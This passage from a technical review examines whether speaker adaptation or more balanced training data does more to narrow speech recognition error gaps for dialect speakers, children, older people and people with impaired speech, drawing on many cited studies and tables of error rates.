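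The gains are larger when the adaptation data includes transcripts. In *A Fine-tuned ASR Model for Historical American Dialect Recordings*, Coats (2026) fine-tuned six Whisper models on a 344-hour collection of conversations recorded across the American South between 1969 and 1983. WER fell by an average of 37% on recordings from the same collection that were not used for training. Coats reports a smaller improvement on a separate collection of African American speech, even though the two varieties share many features. Some of the 37% reduction may therefore come from adapting to the old tapes and the interview style rather than to the dialect.

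Recording conditions are a known problem with the Corpus of Regional African American Language, which Mojarad and Tang also used. *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* (2024) found that fine-tuning Whisper on it improved accuracy "to some extent", but that differences in recording practices affected the results. A model adapted to this corpus could therefore improve by adjusting to the microphones rather than to the dialect.

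One older experiment separates the voice from the dialect. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Can Whisper perform speech-based in-context learning?*, tested Whisper on words in two Chinese dialects, giving it four transcribed examples before each word. The dialects were Chongqing, which belongs to the Mandarin group, and Guangzhou, a form of Cantonese that is very different from standard Mandarin.

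| Examples given to Whisper large | WER, Guangzhou | WER, Chongqing |
|---|---|---|
| None, language set to Chinese | 66.2% | 68.7% |
| Same speaker, same dialect | 27.3% | 49.7% |
| Another speaker, same dialect | 30.5% | 52.9% |
| Same speaker, standard Mandarin | 81.3% | 61.1% |

Examples of the dialect from a different speaker helped recognition far more than examples of the same speaker in Mandarin. For the Guangzhou speakers, examples of their own Mandarin made recognition worse than giving the model no examples, perhaps because they biased it toward Mandarin words. The Mandarin examples were short sentences and the dialect examples were single words, so the format may explain part of the difference. But when the examples were in the dialect, using the speaker's own voice added only about three points.

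## Does adaptation help children, older people and people with impaired speech?

Adaptation removes most of the errors for many people with impaired speech if they can first record many known phrases. Without such recordings, the gains for children, older people and people with dysarthria are mostly small, and the speakers with the most recognition errors before adaptation still have far more than others afterwards. These voices are often deliberately left out of training data. In Delta, the magazine of Delft University of Technology, the speech researcher Odette Scharenborg says her group's Dutch models were trained on 900 hours of recordings of adults with a standard accent and no speech impairment, preferably under sixty.

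### How these voices differ

A child's short vocal tract and high pitch explain part of the mismatch, and methods such as vocal tract length normalisation can correct some of it. But children's speech also seems to vary more from moment to moment. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Test-Time Adaptation for Personalized Child Speech Recognition*, plotted each speaker's features on a map that places similar sounds close together. The variance within one speaker was on average six times as large for children talking to a science tutor as for adults reading audiobooks. The map distorts distances, and conversation varies more than reading, so the true ratio could be much smaller. If children do vary this much, a single transform per child can't fit all of that child's speech equally well.

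Ageing can make articulation less precise and the voice hoarser, and older people hesitate and repeat themselves more. Geng, Xie and colleagues (2024) list these changes in *Homogeneous Speaker Features for On-the-Fly Dysarthric and Elderly Speaker Adaptation* and note that disorders such as Alzheimer's disease add to them. Dysarthric speech tends to be quieter and less clear, sometimes with pauses in unusual places, and it ranges from slightly slurred to almost unintelligible. A person who cannot move the tongue far enough may pronounce two consonants the same way. Adjusting the sound cannot then separate them, just as it cannot separate "pin" and "pen" for a speaker who merges the vowels.

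### Personalising a recogniser with hours of recordings

The largest gains come from Project Euphonia, Google's collection of impaired speech. For *Automatic Speech Recognition of Disordered Speech*, Green, MacDonald and colleagues (2021) asked 432 people to record at least 300 short phrases each. The median speaker recorded 1,529, or about two hours of speech. Models fine-tuned for each speaker had a median WER of 4.6%, compared with 31% for the speaker-independent model. Recognition improved most for the most severely affected speakers. Background noise and a small number of recordings were associated with poor recognition even when the impairment was mild.

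In *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition Trained on Small Disordered Speech Datasets*, Tobin and Tomanek (2021) studied how much of this speech is needed. They started from a model trained on 162,000 hours of typical speech and fine-tuned five of its eight encoder layers for each of 195 Euphonia speakers. The table shows the share of speakers who met a target WER of 15% or lower on home commands such as "Turn on the radio". At a WER of 15%, Google's voice assistant carried out about 80% of commands correctly.

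| Impairment | Speakers | No adaptation | 10 phrases (40 seconds) | 50 phrases (4 minutes) | 250 phrases (18 minutes) | All phrases (about 2 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mild | 69 | 45% | 78% | 93% | 96% | 99% |
| Moderate | 62 | 10% | 32% | 60% | 81% | 94% |
| Severe | 49 | 10% | 8% | 27% | 47% | 69% |

None of the 15 people with typical speech had a WER above 9% on these commands, even without adaptation. Nearly a third of the severely impaired speakers still had a WER above 15% after adaptation with about two hours of recordings.

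A little adaptation data widened the difference between speakers with mild and severe impairment. Without adaptation, the shares of speakers reaching the target in the two groups were 35 percentage points apart. With 50 phrases they were 66 points apart, and the difference fell to 30 points only with all the recordings. This is consistent with the finding that severely affected speakers improved most, because someone whose WER falls from 70% to 20% has gained a great deal but still misses the target.

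Home commands are also an easy test because each is only about three words long. On longer conversational phrases, also read from a prompt, only 52% of severely impaired speakers reached a looser target of 20% with all their data.

For spontaneous speech, Tobin and Tomanek recorded 15 of the speakers talking about a topic of their choice. Personalising the model with recordings of each speaker reading prompts reduced errors in this speech by 17% in relative terms with 10 phrases, 34% with 50, 45% with 250, and 56% with an average of 3,239. The average reduction for read phrases in the larger Euphonia study was 75%, though that figure comes from a different set of people. Error rates were also higher on spontaneous speech, which is what a broadcaster would have to transcribe.

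### Nineteen examples instead of two hours

In *The Universal Personalizer*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid training a separate model for each person. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model that accepts audio, on impaired speech from many people. Half of the training examples contained only a recording to transcribe. The other half also contained ten recordings by the same person with correct transcripts, so the model could learn to use them. For a new speaker, the system puts a few of that person's transcribed recordings in the prompt and changes no weights.

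With 19 examples, the method had a word error rate of 13.9% on 1,740 Euphonia recordings. Nineteen phrases take about 80 seconds to say, judging by the durations in Tobin and Tomanek's study. On the same recordings, models fully personalised for each speaker had an error rate of 11.3%, and an earlier speaker-independent Google model had 17.5%. The comparison with the speaker-independent model somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because that baseline is a different, older model.

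Agarwal's own model gives a cleaner comparison. On the full test set, from about 200 people not in the training data, WER was 16.3% with no examples, 11.3% with five and 9.5% with nineteen. Five examples from a different speaker raised WER to 18.8%, so the model was evidently using the speaker's voice. Fine-tuning on other people's impaired speech mattered even more, since Gemini's WER was 35.8% before it.

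Severely impaired speakers again gained least in relative terms:

| Impairment | Earlier speaker-independent model | Agarwal's model, 19 examples | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 7.3% | 4.2% | 42% |
| Moderate | 19.6% | 11.2% | 43% |
| Severe | 31.3% | 26.7% | 15% |

The gap in error rate between speakers with severe and mild impairment narrowed slightly, from 24.0 points to 22.5, but the ratio of their error rates rose from 4.3 to 6.4. Agarwal and colleagues publish no figure for typical speakers on these recordings, but the mild group's error rate of 4.2% suggests that the phrases are not hard.

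Choosing the examples well could help further. With the five recordings whose transcripts were closest in meaning to the phrase being transcribed, WER fell to 9.9%, nearly as low as with nineteen random ones. A real system could not choose recordings this way because it would need the correct transcript first. Part of the gain may also come from showing the model some of the right words in advance. Methods that a real system could use, such as choosing phrases with varied content, did about as well as random selection.

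### Children, without transcripts

Test-time adaptation requires no extra effort from the speaker. Shi and colleagues tested it on 91 children with an average of 140 utterances each. They used SUTA and SGEM, a variant of SUTA with a different entropy formula and a penalty on improbable outputs. They tested recognisers of two sizes, both trained on 960 hours of audiobooks, and also fine-tuned each one on 129 hours of speech from other children.

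| Recogniser | No adaptation | SUTA | SGEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, audiobooks only | 30.5% | 27.5% | 27.2% |
| Large, audiobooks only | 26.6% | 25.1% | 25.3% |
| Small, fine-tuned on children | 24.3% | 22.8% | 23.8% |
| Large, fine-tuned on children | 23.2% | 22.5% | 23.4% |

These averages give each child equal weight, however much the child spoke. SUTA helped in every setting, but it helped less when the recogniser was already more accurate. For the small model, fine-tuning on other children's speech lowered WER by twice as much as SUTA did.

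Most children benefited, but with the best recogniser, SUTA raised the error rate for 11 of the 91. SUTA raised one child's word error rate by 12.5 points with the large audiobook model but lowered it by 6.2 points with the small fine-tuned model, the biggest improvement for any child in that setting.

Shi and colleagues listened to recordings of the children whose recognition got worse after adaptation and heard many drawn-out sounds and noises that were not words. An entropy method can't detect that such a sound has no correct transcript, so it may make the recogniser more confident about letters that nobody said. To test this, they used seconds per transcribed word as a rough measure of such sounds. Children with more seconds per word gained less in three of the four settings but more in the fourth. The explanation is plausible, but these results support it only weakly.

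The same method, SUTA, gave adults a larger relative improvement. Lin and colleagues, who introduced it, lowered a similar recogniser's WER on audiobooks from 8.6% to 7.3%, a relative reduction of 15%, compared with 10% for the children with the small model. Adaptation narrowed the gap between children and adults from 21.9 to 20.2 percentage points, but the ratio of their WERs rose from 3.5 to 3.8. Much of this gap is unrelated to age, because reading aloud is easier to transcribe than a child's answers to a tutor. The Learning Agency's *Closing the Child Speech Recognition Gap* concludes that even recognisers fine-tuned for children are less accurate than recognisers are for adults.

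Another approach is to try to remove the differences between adults' and children's speech during training. Duan and Chen (2021), in *Senone-aware Adversarial Multi-task Training for Unsupervised Child to Adult Speech Adaptation*, trained a network to produce similar features for the same speech sound, whoever says it. This reduced errors on children's speech by a relative 7.7%, about as much as SUTA does without retraining.

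### Predicting the adjustment from the sound

Geng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *On-the-Fly Feature Based Rapid Speaker Adaptation for Dysarthric and Elderly Speech Recognition*, proposed a way to adapt without a draft transcript. It starts from the spectrum S of an utterance, a table with one row for each of 40 frequency bands and one column for each frame, and factorises it:

S = U·Σ·Vᵀ

The columns of U are patterns across the frequency bands, V shows when each pattern occurs, and Σ gives each pattern's strength. The system keeps only the two or three strongest patterns, which should reflect particular words less than lasting properties of the voice, such as low volume or poor clarity. A network then condenses these patterns into a speaker embedding of 25 numbers. The researchers trained this network to recognise how intelligible a speaker is, or whether the speaker is old, and to produce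 nearly the same embedding for every utterance by the same person.

A second network predicts the LHUC scales directly from the sound and the embedding. To steady its prediction, it averages its internal values h over the speaker's utterances so far:

m = (Σ_t h_t + α·G) / (T + α·N)

T is the number of frames in the current utterance, N is the number in earlier utterances, and G is the sum of the values from those earlier frames. With α = 0.9, 1,000 old frames count as 900, so 200 new frames make up 200/1,100, or 18%, of the average. The prediction can therefore be made from the first utterance and becomes more stable as the person talks, but it still needs a speaker label.

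Geng and colleagues tested the method on single words from 16 people with dysarthria, the same speakers on whom the Hong Kong group had tried Bayesian adaptation to one word. WER fell from 28.7% to 26.9%, close to the 26.6% of ordinary two-pass LHUC. It fell from 66.5% to 61.6% for the least intelligible speakers and from 9.6% to 8.5% for the most intelligible. The gap between these two groups narrowed by nearly four points, but the WER of the least intelligible speakers rose from 6.9 to 7.2 times that of the most intelligible.

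Even these modest gains are probably overestimates. As in the Bayesian experiment, the training data included other recordings of all 16 speakers. The researchers also chose α by comparing results on the test recordings, and with α at 0.8 or 1.0 the improvement was about a third smaller.

### Older people and their interviewers

The test on older people is more informative because it includes a comparison group in the same recordings. It uses American interviews in which clinical investigators assess older participants for cognitive impairment. None of the test speakers appeared in the training data. The participants described a picture and did some other tasks:

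| Adaptation | Investigators, picture | Participants, picture | Investigators, other tasks | Participants, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 36.7% | 19.9% | 47.9% |
| On the fly | 16.9% | 34.6% | 17.9% | 43.8% |
| Using all of a person's speech | 18.0% | 31.9% | 17.4% | 40.9% |

On-the-fly adaptation helped both groups. On the picture task, the investigators gained more, so the gap grew from 16.9 to 17.7 points. On the other tasks, the gap shrank from 28.0 to 26.0 points, but the ratio rose slightly.

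The last row comes from a slower system that averages the embedding over everything a person said and then adapts with LHUC in two passes. It narrowed the gap to 13.9 points on the picture task and 23.5 on the others, and lowered the ratio from 1.86 to 1.77 and from 2.41 to 2.35, respectively. This is one of the few unsupervised results that meet the stricter test of compensation. The evidence is still limited, because the picture task contains only 0.6 hours of speech, or about 24 seconds per person, and Geng and colleagues did not test whether the change in the gap could be due to chance.

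Neither age nor a lack of training data fully explains the remaining gap. Some participants may have had dementia, and an investigator's routine questions are easier to predict than a description of a picture. The training set also included 244 older participants from the same kind of interview, so the recogniser had been trained on many similar voices.

### Eight speakers with dysarthria, on video

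A video of the lips can supply information that unclear speech lacks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Sentence-Level Dysarthric Audio-Visual Speech Recognition via Test-Time Adaptation*, applied SGEM to recognisers that use both sound and lip movements. Their strongest recogniser on average, ViSpeR, had learned from 5,412 hours of speech in five languages, 787 of them in Mandarin. It adapted to one sentence at a time in ten steps. The table gives the character error rate for each of eight Mandarin speakers:

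| Speaker | No adaptation | After ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 48.8% | 47.9% |
| 04 | 57.4% | 53.0% |
| 01 | 58.9% | 47.1% |
| 03 | 74.5% | 66.7% |
| 02 | 83.1% | 76.9% |
| 10 | 96.7% | 90.3% |
| 06 | 139.3% | 97.9% |
| 44 | 146.5% | 99.6% |

The error rate fell for all eight speakers, and the average fell from 88% to 72%. The two speakers with the highest error rates account for 70% of that improvement, so adaptation narrowed the gap between speakers. However, these two speakers' transcripts were still no more accurate overall than a blank page, which would have an error rate of 100%. Before adaptation, ViSpeR had output text they hadn't said, and the extra characters pushed their error rates above 100%. Adaptation mostly stopped this, and some sentences came out partly right.

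For speaker 44, a smaller recogniser fine-tuned on the other seven speakers had an error rate of 87.3% before any adaptation, well below the adapted ViSpeR's. Test-time adaptation lowered the smaller recogniser's error rate by at most 2.5 points for any speaker. Wang and colleagues did not test typical speakers on the same sentences, but differences in material could not explain error rates this high.

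### Who is left out

The methods that work best also require the most effort from speakers, who may have little energy for it. Tobin and Tomanek cite an estimate of four to seven hours to record 1,500 phrases, because the speaker has to start and stop each recording and move on to the next prompt. That is hard for someone with a motor or cognitive impairment. Their study included only people who had made more than 1,000 recordings, so its success rates may not hold for people who could not record that many.

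Collecting nineteen phrases is much less demanding, but they still need correct transcripts. Usually the speaker reads from prompts, which young children and some people with dementia cannot do. Recordings may also go out of date. About 39% of Tobin and Tomanek's speakers had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that progressively weakens the muscles used for speech, so a model fitted to their earlier recordings may fit their voices less well a year later.

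A guest who appears once on a programme depends on unsupervised adaptation, which helps least when the recogniser's first transcript is mostly wrong. Geng's method does not rely on that transcript, but the recogniser still got more than six in ten words wrong for the least intelligible speakers.

In their survey of fairness in speech technology, Lin and colleagues point out that software for detecting the end of an utterance assumes pauses of ordinary length, so it can cut off a person who pauses mid-sentence. The words that never reach the recogniser count as errors in the transcript and leave less speech for adaptation.

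## Do the gains come from knowing the speaker or from better-matched data?

Most of the gain in recent experiments comes from data that match the recordings in setting, wording or accent, whoever is speaking. Knowing the individual voice usually adds less, although it seems to matter more for very unusual speech. The difference matters in practice because someone has to collect and transcribe matched data beforehand.

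### One adapter for everyone or one for each voice

Katkov and Liotta made the most direct comparison. They tested Whisper unadapted, with a separate LoRA adapter (a small set of added weights) for each voice, and with one pooled adapter for all the selected voices. Each comparison used the same held-out recordings, and they averaged the results over five samples of voices. The table gives some of the word error rates:

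| Recordings | Whisper model | No adaptation | Individual adapters | Pooled adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoxPopuli (European Parliament) | base | 12.93% | 12.02% | 11.27% |
| VoxPopuli | small | 11.13% | 10.37% | 8.65% |
| VoxPopuli | medium | 10.24% | 9.80% | 9.81% |
| Common Voice | tiny | 19.66% | 18.69% | 19.31% |
| Common Voice | medium | 7.11% | 6.94% | 6.75% |
| LibriSpeech (audiobooks) | medium | 6.36% | 6.17% | 6.74% |

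On parliamentary speeches with Whisper small, the individual adapters achieved less than a third of the pooled adapter's improvement. The rest probably came from features the speeches share, such as vocabulary, the acoustics of the chamber and the style of the transcripts. But this is the most extreme result in the study. With Whisper medium, individual and pooled adapters did equally well, and the adapted small model was more accurate than the adapted medium one, which is hard to explain. On Common Voice and LibriSpeech, the differences between pooled and individual adapters were all smaller than the margins of error.

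The Common Voice averages mix easy and difficult voices. When Katkov and Liotta ranked the voices by their error rates before adaptation, the pooled adapter came out ahead in every band below. The figures are reductions in WER, in percentage points:

| Whisper model | Hardest 10%, individual | Hardest 10%, pooled | Middle 40–60%, individual | Middle 40–60%, pooled | Easiest 20%, individual | Easiest 20%, pooled |
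|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base | 8.77 | 10.91 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| small | 6.22 | 8.08 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| medium | 5.06 | 6.66 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.51 |

Ranking the voices on the test recordings inflates the gains for the hardest ones. This should affect both kinds of adapter about equally, so it does not explain why the pooled adapter did better.

Pooled adaptation narrowed the WER gap between hard and easy voices in percentage points, but not always as a ratio. In a separate analysis, the tiny model's WER for the hardest tenth fell from 6.3 times that of the easiest fifth to 5.2 times. With the medium model, the ratio rose slightly, from 7.5 to 7.7, because errors fell by a larger percentage for the easy voices.

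These bands group voices by difficulty, not by demographics. A "voice" is a label in the dataset: a reader's number in LibriSpeech, a speaker's number in VoxPopuli, and an anonymous account in Common Voice, which may not correspond to one person. An account in the hardest tenth could belong to someone with a strong accent or a bad microphone. Katkov and Liotta give no results by gender, accent or age, so their study does not directly measure gaps between such groups.

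The pooled adapter also had two advantages. It was trained on speech from all the selected voices, so with twenty voices it would have had twenty times as much training speech as any individual adapter. That speech included every voice in the test. The experiment therefore does not show that other people's speech is as useful for adaptation as the speaker's own. Showing that would require comparing equal amounts of each.

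### Equal amounts of one's own speech and other people's

Nachesa and Niculae (2024), in *kNN For Whisper And Its Effect On Bias And Speaker Adaptation*, made such a comparison, using retrieval instead of adapters. They left Whisper's weights unchanged and built a store from correctly transcribed recordings. For every word or word fragment in the transcripts, the store holds Whisper's internal values just before that point, together with the correct fragment. When Whisper transcribes a new recording, the system looks up the few stored entries closest to its current internal values. Each entry votes for its own fragment, with closer entries counting more, and the system mixes the votes with Whisper's own probabilities:

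p(y) = λ·p_store(y) + (1 − λ)·p_Whisper(y)

Suppose Whisper gives the correct fragment a probability of 0.3 and a wrong one 0.5, while the votes are 0.75 for the correct fragment and 0.25 for the wrong one. With λ = 0.4, the correct fragment gets 0.4·0.75 + 0.6·0.3 = 0.48 and the wrong one gets 0.4·0.25 + 0.6·0.5 = 0.40. The system now writes the correct one.

Nachesa and Niculae tested four conditions on 33 speakers from RixVox, a collection of Swedish parliamentary speech:

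| Contents of the store | Average WER |
|---|---|
| No store | 16.09% |
| The speaker's own speech | 15.69% |
| Random entries, equal in number | 15.94% |
| Everyone's speech | 13.87% |

With stores of equal size, the speaker's own speech was better than random speech by only 0.25 points. Enlarging the random store to include everyone's speech gained another 2.07 points. The amount of Swedish parliamentary speech evidently mattered much more than who had spoken it. Nachesa and Niculae do not test whether the 0.25 points could be due to chance. However, transcribing a recording took only about 7 seconds with a small store, compared with about 75 seconds with the full one.

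Retrieval is a weak test of adaptation to a voice, though, because the internal values come from the part of Whisper that produces the text and so reflect the wording as well as the sound. In one Dutch example, Whisper had just output "willen" ("want to") and was about to output the verb "aanstippen" ("touch on"). The closest stored entries came from similar phrases, some with the same verb. Such a store may capture a parliament's habitual phrases more than anyone's pronunciation. A method that changes how the model processes sound might benefit more from the speaker's own recordings.

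Nachesa and Niculae also measured the effect of a shared store on groups of Dutch speakers in Common Voice:

| Group | WER without the store | WER with the store | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 4.69% | 4.27% | 9% |
| Men | 4.70% | 4.55% | 3% |
| Speakers from Belgium | 5.30% | 4.97% | 6% |
| Speakers from the Netherlands | 4.47% | 4.30% | 4% |

The gap between the two countries narrowed from 0.83 points to 0.67, and it also narrowed in relative terms. The store had about twenty times as many recordings from the Netherlands as from Belgium, so a pooled method does not always favour the group that supplied most of the data. Recognition was equally accurate for women and men without the store, and slightly better for women with it. Using the store made recognition worse for teenagers, who were already among the age groups with the most errors.

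These changes are all small. The women's test set has 1,048 recordings, so if each has about ten words, the improvement for women is about 44 fewer errors. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of accent from that of vocabulary, because Belgian Dutch has some words of its own.

### How much of the gain reaches unfamiliar speakers?

Pooled data can only make up for missing training speech if they help people who are not in the pool. Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, tested this with about 950 hours of recordings from more than 1,100 people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy and stroke. They fine-tuned Parakeet, a public recogniser from Nvidia, while holding back some recordings by 300 of these people. They then compared the held-back recordings with recordings of 124 people the model had never heard. The table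 gives character error rates:

| Speaker | Sentence | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | New | 9.32% | 5.02% | 46% |
| Not in the training data | New | 9.89% | 6.42% | 35% |
| In the training data | Read in training, but only by others | 14.45% | 1.86% | 87% |
| Not in the training data | Read in training | 16.18% | 2.58% | 84% |

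On new sentences, unfamiliar speakers got about three quarters of the relative improvement that familiar speakers did. The remaining quarter may not come entirely from knowing the speaker's voice, because the familiar speakers' test recordings came from the same sessions as their training recordings and so probably shared a microphone and a room.

Familiar sentences made a larger difference than familiar speakers. Part of this difference comes from length, because the repeated prompts are often short commands. When Nguyen and colleagues matched recordings by length, new sentences had 1.7 times as many errors as familiar ones, down from 2.5 times. But the original Parakeet model did worse on the familiar sentences than on the new ones, so the familiar sentences are not easier in themselves. In any study of personalisation where people read from a shared list of prompts, a model may therefore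 appear to have learned someone's voice when it has learned the prompts instead.

The pooled data also helped most with the speakers who were hardest to recognise. Nguyen and colleagues grouped the 124 new speakers by how many errors Whisper made on them, and using a different recogniser for the grouping avoids inflating the gains. On new sentences, fine-tuning removed 20% of the errors in the mildest group and 41% in the most severe, whose character error rate fell from 51.9% to 30.6%. The gap between the two groups' error rates fell from 49.5 points to 28.7, and the ratio from 22 to 16. The improvement therefore meets both tests of compensation, even though the model had no information about the individual speakers. But fine-tuning needed hundreds of hours of transcribed impaired speech, and the model still got nearly a third of the characters wrong for the most severe group.

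A small experiment on dialect suggests the same answer. *Mići Princ* (2026) describes a recogniser fine-tuned on an audiobook of *The Little Prince* in Chakavian, a dialect of Croatian. WER fell by 63% for two voices that were prominent in the training data, and by 45% and 40% for two that were absent from it. All four voices read parts of the same book, so the unfamiliar speakers shared the text's style with the training data as well as the dialect.

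Pooling does not necessarily help the worse-recognised group more. In *Beyond Aggregate WER*, Kellert, Harish and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters on 15.6 hours of online Spanish lessons, in which English-speaking learners supplied about 24% of the words. With the open model MOSS-Transcribe-Diarize, WER fell by a relative 38% for both groups, from 38.8% to 24.0% for learners and from 21.8% to 13.5% for instructors. The gap narrowed from 17.0 points to 10.6, but the learners' error rate was still almost 1.8 times the instructors'. Whisper improved much less, with reductions of 7% for learners and 6% for instructors.

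Kellert and colleagues also tried adding speech from other sources, including bilingual conversations and recordings of learners outside the classroom. None of the seven mixtures did better than the lessons alone, although one of the added collections was several times larger. Adding recordings of similar speakers in a different setting therefore did not improve recognition.

There is also a hint in the same study that training on a test speaker's voice helps. The MOSS adapter lowered WER by 3.1 points in tests where no learner appeared in both the training and test recordings. It lowered WER by 10.1 points in the final test, but the researchers had separated that data only by session, so some learners may have appeared in both sets. The sessions also differed in other ways, so it is impossible to say how much of the extra improvement came from training on the same speakers.

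### Changing the training data instead

The alternative to any kind of adaptation is to train on more speech from the neglected group in the first place. In their 2021 experiment, Garnerin and colleagues trained an end-to-end recogniser from scratch on LibriSpeech audiobooks, varying how many of the books had women as readers:

| Books read by women | Books read by men | WER, women | WER, men | Women's WER minus men's |
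|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,671 | 14.7% | 9.1% | 5.6 points |
| 1,145 | 2,671 | 10.9% | 8.3% | 2.6 points |
| 1,908 | 1,908 | 11.0% | 9.1% | 1.9 points |
| 2,671 | 1,145 | 9.6% | 8.3% | 1.3 points |
| 2,671 | 0 | 10.9% | 12.7% | −1.8 points |

The largest change is between the top two rows, where adding 1,145 women's books to the men's lowered women's errors by 26% and men's by 9%. The 26% reduction is about three times the average for unsupervised two-pass speaker adaptation in the 2020 meta-analysis, though the systems are too different for a strict comparison. Raising women's share of the books further, from 30% to 70%, halved the remaining gap without increasing men's errors.

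Adding men's speech to the training data also helped women, whose WER fell from 10.9% with only the 2,671 books read by women to 9.6% with another 1,145 read by men. Some of what a recogniser needs to learn about English does not depend on the speaker.

The choice of training speakers mattered about as much as the balance between women and men. Garnerin and colleagues made two more training sets, each with a different selection of books but equal numbers read by women and men. Models trained on these sets had overall WERs of 9.3% and 7.7%. That difference is about as large as the average gap between women's and men's WERs in the two models. The test set contained only 40 readers, so a few training voices that happened to resemble them could have had a large effect.

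In *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, fine-tuning the pretrained Whisper small model on audiobooks read only by men cut women's errors by 27% and men's by 7%, which almost eliminated the gap. By contrast, Garnerin and colleagues' men-only model had the largest gap in their study. The results probably differ because their model was trained on no women's speech, whereas Whisper had presumably already been trained on a lot of it. Whisper may instead have lacked training on audiobooks. If so, a gap between groups in a pretrained model can have a cause that more speech from the group with more errors would not specifically address.

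The LibriSpeech and Whisper experiments need repeating before anyone relies on their exact gaps, because each of these conditions rests on a single training run. Going from no women's books to 30% in the LibriSpeech experiment changed the ratio of the higher to the lower WER by about 0.3, and so did men-only fine-tuning of Whisper. In the voice-command test by Ginjala and colleagues, this ratio for gender had to change by more than 0.53 to exceed the variation between training seeds. That threshold comes from a different model and test, so it does not refute either result.

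Balance seems to matter less in pretraining, where a model learns from speech without transcripts. With an end-to-end recogniser, Zanon Boito and colleagues found that balanced pretraining improved recognition for both women and men but barely changed the relative gap. *Don't speak too fast* (2021) found that adding a small amount of speech from the under-represented sex often made a model as good as one pretrained on balanced data, and sometimes better. But one of the two models tested quickly became less accurate at recognising women's speech sounds as the share of men's voices rose.

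When speech differs greatly for physical reasons, additional training data help but leave a wide gap. *Improving ASR Fairness for Cleft Lip and Palate Speech* (2025) reports that adding recordings of people with a cleft to Whisper's fine-tuning data improved both WER and a fairness score for women and men. With one such mixture of training data, WER was still 36% for women with a cleft, compared with 10% for women without one, and 23% for men with a cleft, compared with 4% for men without one.

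The evidence from Dutch is harder to interpret. In *Everyone deserves their voice to be heard*, Raes, Lensink and Pechenizkiy (2023) tested Whisper on Common Voice and on recordings from a public broadcaster, and reported large differences in WER by gender, age and accent. To address these, they fine-tuned Whisper on more diverse speech, but the published summary gives no error rates. In *Spraakwaterval*, a set of preliminary slides from the same project, Raes and Lensink (2023) reported no sign of a difference between women and men before or after fine-tuning. *Improving the Inclusivity of Dutch Speech Recognition by Fine-tuning Whisper* (2025) compares fine-tuning on one group's speech with fine-tuning on all groups together. It does not state whether the same people appear in the training and test recordings, so familiar voices could account for part of any improvement.

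### What the individual voice still adds

One method combines a change in training with rough information about the speaker. Veliche and Fung (2023), in *Improving Fairness and Robustness in End-to-End Speech Recognition through Unsupervised Clustering*, worked at Meta with 22,000 hours of public Facebook videos. They had no demographic labels, so they could not balance the data. Instead they cut the recordings into 10-second pieces, computed a speaker embedding for each, and sorted the pieces automatically into 50 clusters of similar-sounding speech. During training, the recogniser received the number of the cluster as an extra input. In a tenth of cases it received the label "unknown" instead, and it always received "unknown" when transcribing new recordings. The finished system therefore did not adapt to anyone. The results varied by group:

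| Test | Group | WER, ordinary training | WER, training with clusters | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual conversations | Women | 10.94% | 10.75% | 2% |
| Casual conversations | Men | 17.54% | 15.58% | 11% |
| Voice commands | Women | 6.42% | 6.02% | 6% |
| Voice commands | Men | 8.45% | 8.21% | 3% |
| Voice commands | White speakers | 6.15% | 5.79% | 6% |
| Voice commands | Black speakers | 8.65% | 8.31% | 4% |
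| Voice commands | Native speakers, northeastern US | 7.25% | 6.90% | 5% |
| Voice commands | Native speakers from outside the US | 11.16% | 10.36% | 7% |
| Voice commands | Non-native speakers | 8.52% | 8.44% | 1% |

Every group improved, but some gaps narrowed and others widened. In casual conversations, men had many more errors than women, and the gap narrowed from 6.6 points to 4.8. In voice commands, the gap between men and women widened slightly. The gap between Black and White speakers stayed at 2.5 points, but the ratio between their error rates rose a little. The gap with native speakers from the northeastern US narrowed for native speakers from outside the US but widened for non-native speakers.

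Veliche and Fung also tried giving the recogniser the correct cluster number for each test recording. This lowered WER by a further 5% relative, averaged across groups, which is about as much as the training method had gained. Even a coarse description of the voice therefore helped a model that had already learned from varied speech. They left the cluster number out of the finished system for privacy and speed. They do not publish the figures for each group, so it is unclear whether the extra information narrowed any gap.

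The clearest evidence that a speaker's own recordings help comes from impaired speech. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, five transcribed examples from the same person improved recognition, while five from someone else made it worse. Two people with dysarthria may differ from each other as much as either differs from a typical speaker, so one person's recordings are a poor guide to another's speech. But the model had first been trained on many people's impaired speech, and that training removed almost three times as many errors per hundred words as nineteen examples from the speaker did afterwards.

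To compare the two remedies directly, researchers would train the same recogniser once on balanced data and once on an equal amount of unbalanced data, then test both versions with and without unsupervised adaptation to each speaker. If individual adaptation can replace balanced data, the gap between groups should be as small for the unbalanced model with adaptation as for the balanced model without it. The experiments described here each vary only the training data or only the adaptation, or use pooled data that already include the group in question.

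Collecting more balanced data takes time for recording and transcription, and it can also raise ethical problems. Lin and colleagues point out that some projects collected speech from under-represented groups without the community's consent and without benefiting it. They add that researchers now argue such communities should decide how others collect and use their speech.
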